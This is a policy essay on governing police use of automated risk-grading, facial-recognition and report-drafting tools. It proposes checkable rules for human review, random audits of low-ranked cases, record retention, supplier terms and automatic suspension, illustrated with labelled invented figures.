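An officer's reasons mean little if the officer had no time to form them. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, suggests that organisations have an active duty to train the people who review automated decisions and to assess the quality of their reviews. The report covers general data-protection law, not police processing for law enforcement, but a police force could adopt the same standard. It also describes an Austrian case in which staff discussed results with the people concerned, one of several controls that weighed against calling the decisions solely automated. Such discussions would suit risk grades, because a victim often knows what the software has missed.

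> The force must set a minimum checking time for each tool and provide enough trained staff to meet it. An officer may refuse to act on an output she has had no time to check. No manager may set a target for how often officers agree with a tool or count overrides against an officer.

Checking 2,400 risk grades a quarter at ten minutes each takes 400 hours, close to a full-time post. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* lists the human in the loop among the costs a force should consider, along with the capacity to act on faster risk assessments. If a force doesn't have the staff time for this checking, it should use the tool on fewer cases.

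### Cases the tool ranked low

CENTRIC recommends dip sampling (checking a small selection of cases) to detect abuse and anomalies. The sample must include cases that nobody investigated.

Kent tested its tool on 931 old cases. It would have recommended 289 for investigation and missed 26 that police had solved. McFadzien and colleagues divide those 26 by all 931 cases and report about 3 per cent false negatives. But police had solved only 139 of the cases, so the tool would have missed 19 per cent of the solved ones. A chief constable who reads only the first figure could badly underestimate the share of solvable cases the force would lose.

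Old records also can't show whether police could have solved the cases they closed early. To find out, Kent Police sent 788 randomly selected cases for full investigation, including 428 that the tool would have screened out. *Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) reports that police solved 19 of the 360 cases the tool recommended (5.3 per cent) and three of the 428 it didn't (0.7 per cent). With only three solved cases, the true rate in the second group could plausibly be as high as 2 per cent. Kent Police helped to fund the research, so an outside audit would be useful.

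> Each quarter, the tool's owner must draw a random sample of the cases the tool ranked low. An officer who has not seen the ranking must investigate or reassess each sampled case in full.

This is an expensive check, but a force could spread a smaller sample over several quarters.

### Records, suppliers and the power to stop

An auditor or a defence lawyer can't test an output that nobody kept.

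> For as long as the force keeps the case file, it must also keep the input, the output as the officer saw it, the software version and settings, any instructions the user typed, and the officer's own entries. If the case leads to a charge, the officer must give this record to the prosecutor, including any output that pointed to someone other than the person charged.

A settlement in Detroit requires investigators to send prosecutors the search reports whenever police used facial recognition at any stage of a case that leads to charges. It also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when facial recognition was used as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The words "at any stage" are valuable because a detective might otherwise leave out the match once she had better evidence. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The record of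 one face search may include photographs of nine innocent people, so the force should restrict access to it and delete it along with the case file.

A force can keep and test only what its supplier allows. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the manufacturer of a facial recognition system had refused to release details that would have allowed tests for bias, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that it left the force unable to meet its own equality duty, which the force couldn't delegate. CENTRIC recommends contract terms on audit, access, updates and exit.

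> The supplier must let the force and its auditors test the tool on the force's own data, report known faults within five working days, and hand over all records in a usable format when the contract ends. It may change the model or its settings only with the force's written consent.

Suppliers may charge more for these terms or decline to bid, and a small force has little power to insist on them. PoliceAI or a group of forces could negotiate them once on behalf of all forces. Existing contracts may not change until renewal.

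Someone must also have the power to switch the tool off. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* says it should be clear who is accountable for an AI tool's performance and for the use of its output. In the College of Policing's *Appendix 2*, a project lead sets the monitoring requirements and then hands over to a product manager. The College wants forces to set their own thresholds that trigger human review, retesting and another referral to the ethics committee.

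The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) strongly encourages an independently chaired ethics committee for high-risk tools, run by the office of the police and crime commissioner. Its advice doesn't bind the chief constable, who might be reluctant to stop a tool the force has just paid for. The rule should therefore make suspension automatic:

> [Name and rank] is responsible for this tool and must suspend it within 24 hours if an audit finds that officers corrected fewer than half of its dangerous errors, if the supplier changes it without consent, or if staff cannot meet the minimum checking time. Only the chief constable may restart it, after publishing the reasons and the ethics committee's advice.

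The force should choose these conditions before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose ones the tool already meets. Suspending the tool has risks too, because officers may have come to depend on it. CENTRIC advises forces to record the risks of not using AI, and the College of Policing advises them to work out how stopping a tool would affect other systems. A control room should practise working without its software before it has to.

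### A domestic-abuse risk grade

Suppose a force uses software to grade domestic-abuse reports as either standard or high risk. (Real tools may have more grades, but two keep the arithmetic simple.) Its policy currently reads:

> The risk tool supports professional judgment. A human makes the final decision.

This is almost impossible to breach. A checkable version would be longer:

> The officer who spoke to the victim must record her own grade and main reason before she opens the tool's grade. If the two grades match, that grade stands. If they differ, a sergeant must read both and set the final grade within 24 hours, and the higher grade applies until the sergeant does so. Whoever sets the final grade must record the fact that decided it and the source of that fact. The tool's grade does not count as a deciding fact. The officer must tell the victim the final grade and ask whether anything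 is missing.

The completed record for an invented case might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own grade | 21:14 | High |
| Main reason and source | 21:14 | He held her by the throat on Sunday (victim, on body-worn video) |
| Tool's grade | 21:16 | Standard |
| What the officer could not check | 21:20 | Reports to the neighbouring force |
| Sergeant's final grade | 22:05 | High |
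| Deciding fact and source | 22:05 | Her voice was still hoarse two days later (emergency call) |
| Victim's response | 22:20 | He still has a key to her flat |

The times show that the officer formed her view before she saw the tool's grade. The officers can act on the victim's answer that night by arranging for a new lock.

At the end of the quarter, auditors randomly select 400 of the 2,400 reports the tool graded, and a panel decides the right grade for each. The numbers are invented.

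| Grades compared with the panel's | Too low | Too high | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Officers, before seeing the tool's grade | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Final grades | 33 | 18 | 51 |

Judged by the total number of mistakes, the arrangement works well, because the final grades contain fewer than either the tool's grades or the officers' own. The two override rates also look good. The final grade differed from the tool's in 26 of the 60 cases where the tool was wrong (43 per cent) and in 17 of the 340 where it was right (5 per cent).

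But the mistakes that could get someone killed are in the "too low" column. Officers recognised the danger in 28 of the 40 cases that the tool graded too low, but the sergeant restored the tool's grade in 16 of those 28, so the force corrected only 12 of the 40, or 30 per cent. Without the provisional entries, the auditors would have seen only the 30 per cent correction rate and might have sent the officers for more training, although the problem lies with the sergeants.

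The auditors then read the 16 records. If 11 of them give no deciding fact except the tool's grade, the sergeants who wrote them have broken the rule, and the force can ask each sergeant why. They may have been short of time or never trained to question the tool.

A correction rate of 30 per cent also triggers the suspension clause, and the true rate is probably below half even allowing for the small sample. The chief constable could restart the tool under a different rule, in which the higher of the two grades always stands. In this sample, that would have left 12 grades too low instead of 33, but 65 too high instead of 18. Across all 2,400 reports, about 126 more women each quarter would get protection they need, and about 282 more would get protection they don't need. The force may not have enough officers for that, but it could use these figures to decide.

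### How the auditors know which grades were wrong

The audit depends on a panel of two experienced assessors, at least one from outside the unit. They grade each report independently, using only the evidence available on the day and without seeing the tool's grade, the officers' grades or what happened afterwards. They should listen to the emergency call and watch the body-worn video, because assessors who read only the officer's summary will tend to agree with the officer. At 20 minutes a report for each assessor, the grading takes about 270 hours a quarter.

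The panel will make mistakes too. If its members disagree about 100 of the 400 reports, the finding that the tool was wrong in 60 means little, so the force should publish how often members agreed before they discussed each case. The assessors might also speak to some of the victims again, where that is safe and the victims are willing, because the file won't contain answers to questions that nobody asked on the night.

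Judging the risk grades by whether partners attack the women again can give the wrong answer when police protection works, although it would be cheaper. Suppose 100 women are in such danger that 40 would suffer another attack if the police did nothing. Officers grade all 100 as high risk, and the protection prevents half of the attacks, so 20 women suffer one. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would count the other 80 as false alarms, including the 20 whom the protection saved, so more effective protection would make the grades look less accurate.

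Outcomes can also make a bad grade look good. A woman with a standard grade may escape harm because her partner happens to be in prison, or she may be attacked again and not report it.

A serious attack on a woman whose case was graded standard should still prompt a review of that case. The auditors should keep these reviews apart from the random sample, because adding cases chosen for their bad outcomes would make the tool look less accurate than it is.

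### Live alerts and drafted reports

An officer who receives a live alert can't write down a provisional view while a man walks past her. The rule has to limit what she does in those seconds and leave the paperwork until afterwards:

> An alert permits an officer to approach a person and ask who he is. Before detaining him because of the alert, she must compare his face with the watchlist image and consider any identification he offers. If that identification reliably shows that he is someone else, she must let him go unless she has grounds that do not come from the alert. By the end of the shift, she must record what she compared, what he told her and what she did, even if she took no action.

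The Reno officer who arrested Jason Killinger would have breached this clause, because Killinger had shown him a driving licence in another name.

The decision is harder when the man refuses to answer, because the officer then has only two faces to compare. If the wanted person is suspected of murder, a force might decide that a close resemblance justifies detaining the man while she checks his identity, provided she has reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the wanted person is suspected of a minor theft, the force might tell her to let the man go, and accept that some thieves will learn to avoid arrest by staying silent.

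The last part of the clause matters for the audit because, if officers record only arrests, the force can't tell how many innocent people they stopped or how many alerts they rightly dismissed. Even with full records, the force won't know how many wanted people walked past without an alert, so it should also add volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and have the volunteers walk past the cameras.

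With a drafted report, the officer usually has time, and the danger is that she adopts the software's account as her own.

> Before opening a generated draft, the officer must record a short account of what she saw, did and suspected. If a statement in the draft identifies a person, quotes someone or supports an element of the offence, she must either check it against the recording or document it came from or mark it as her own recollection. Nobody may use software to generate the reasons for a decision. The force must keep the first draft and the instructions that produced it.

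The clause covers only certain statements because checking all 40 sentences of a report could take longer than writing it. An error elsewhere, such as the colour of a sofa, may go uncorrected, though a defence lawyer could occasionally use it to help the defendant.

An auditor compares a random sample of first drafts with the recordings and the signed reports. Suppose 50 drafts contain 80 wrong statements, and officers corrected 48 but introduced ten new ones. The signed reports would then contain 42 wrong statements. The auditor should also check whether officers added details the microphone couldn't record. If hardly any of the 50 reports contain such a detail, the officers are probably only editing the transcript.
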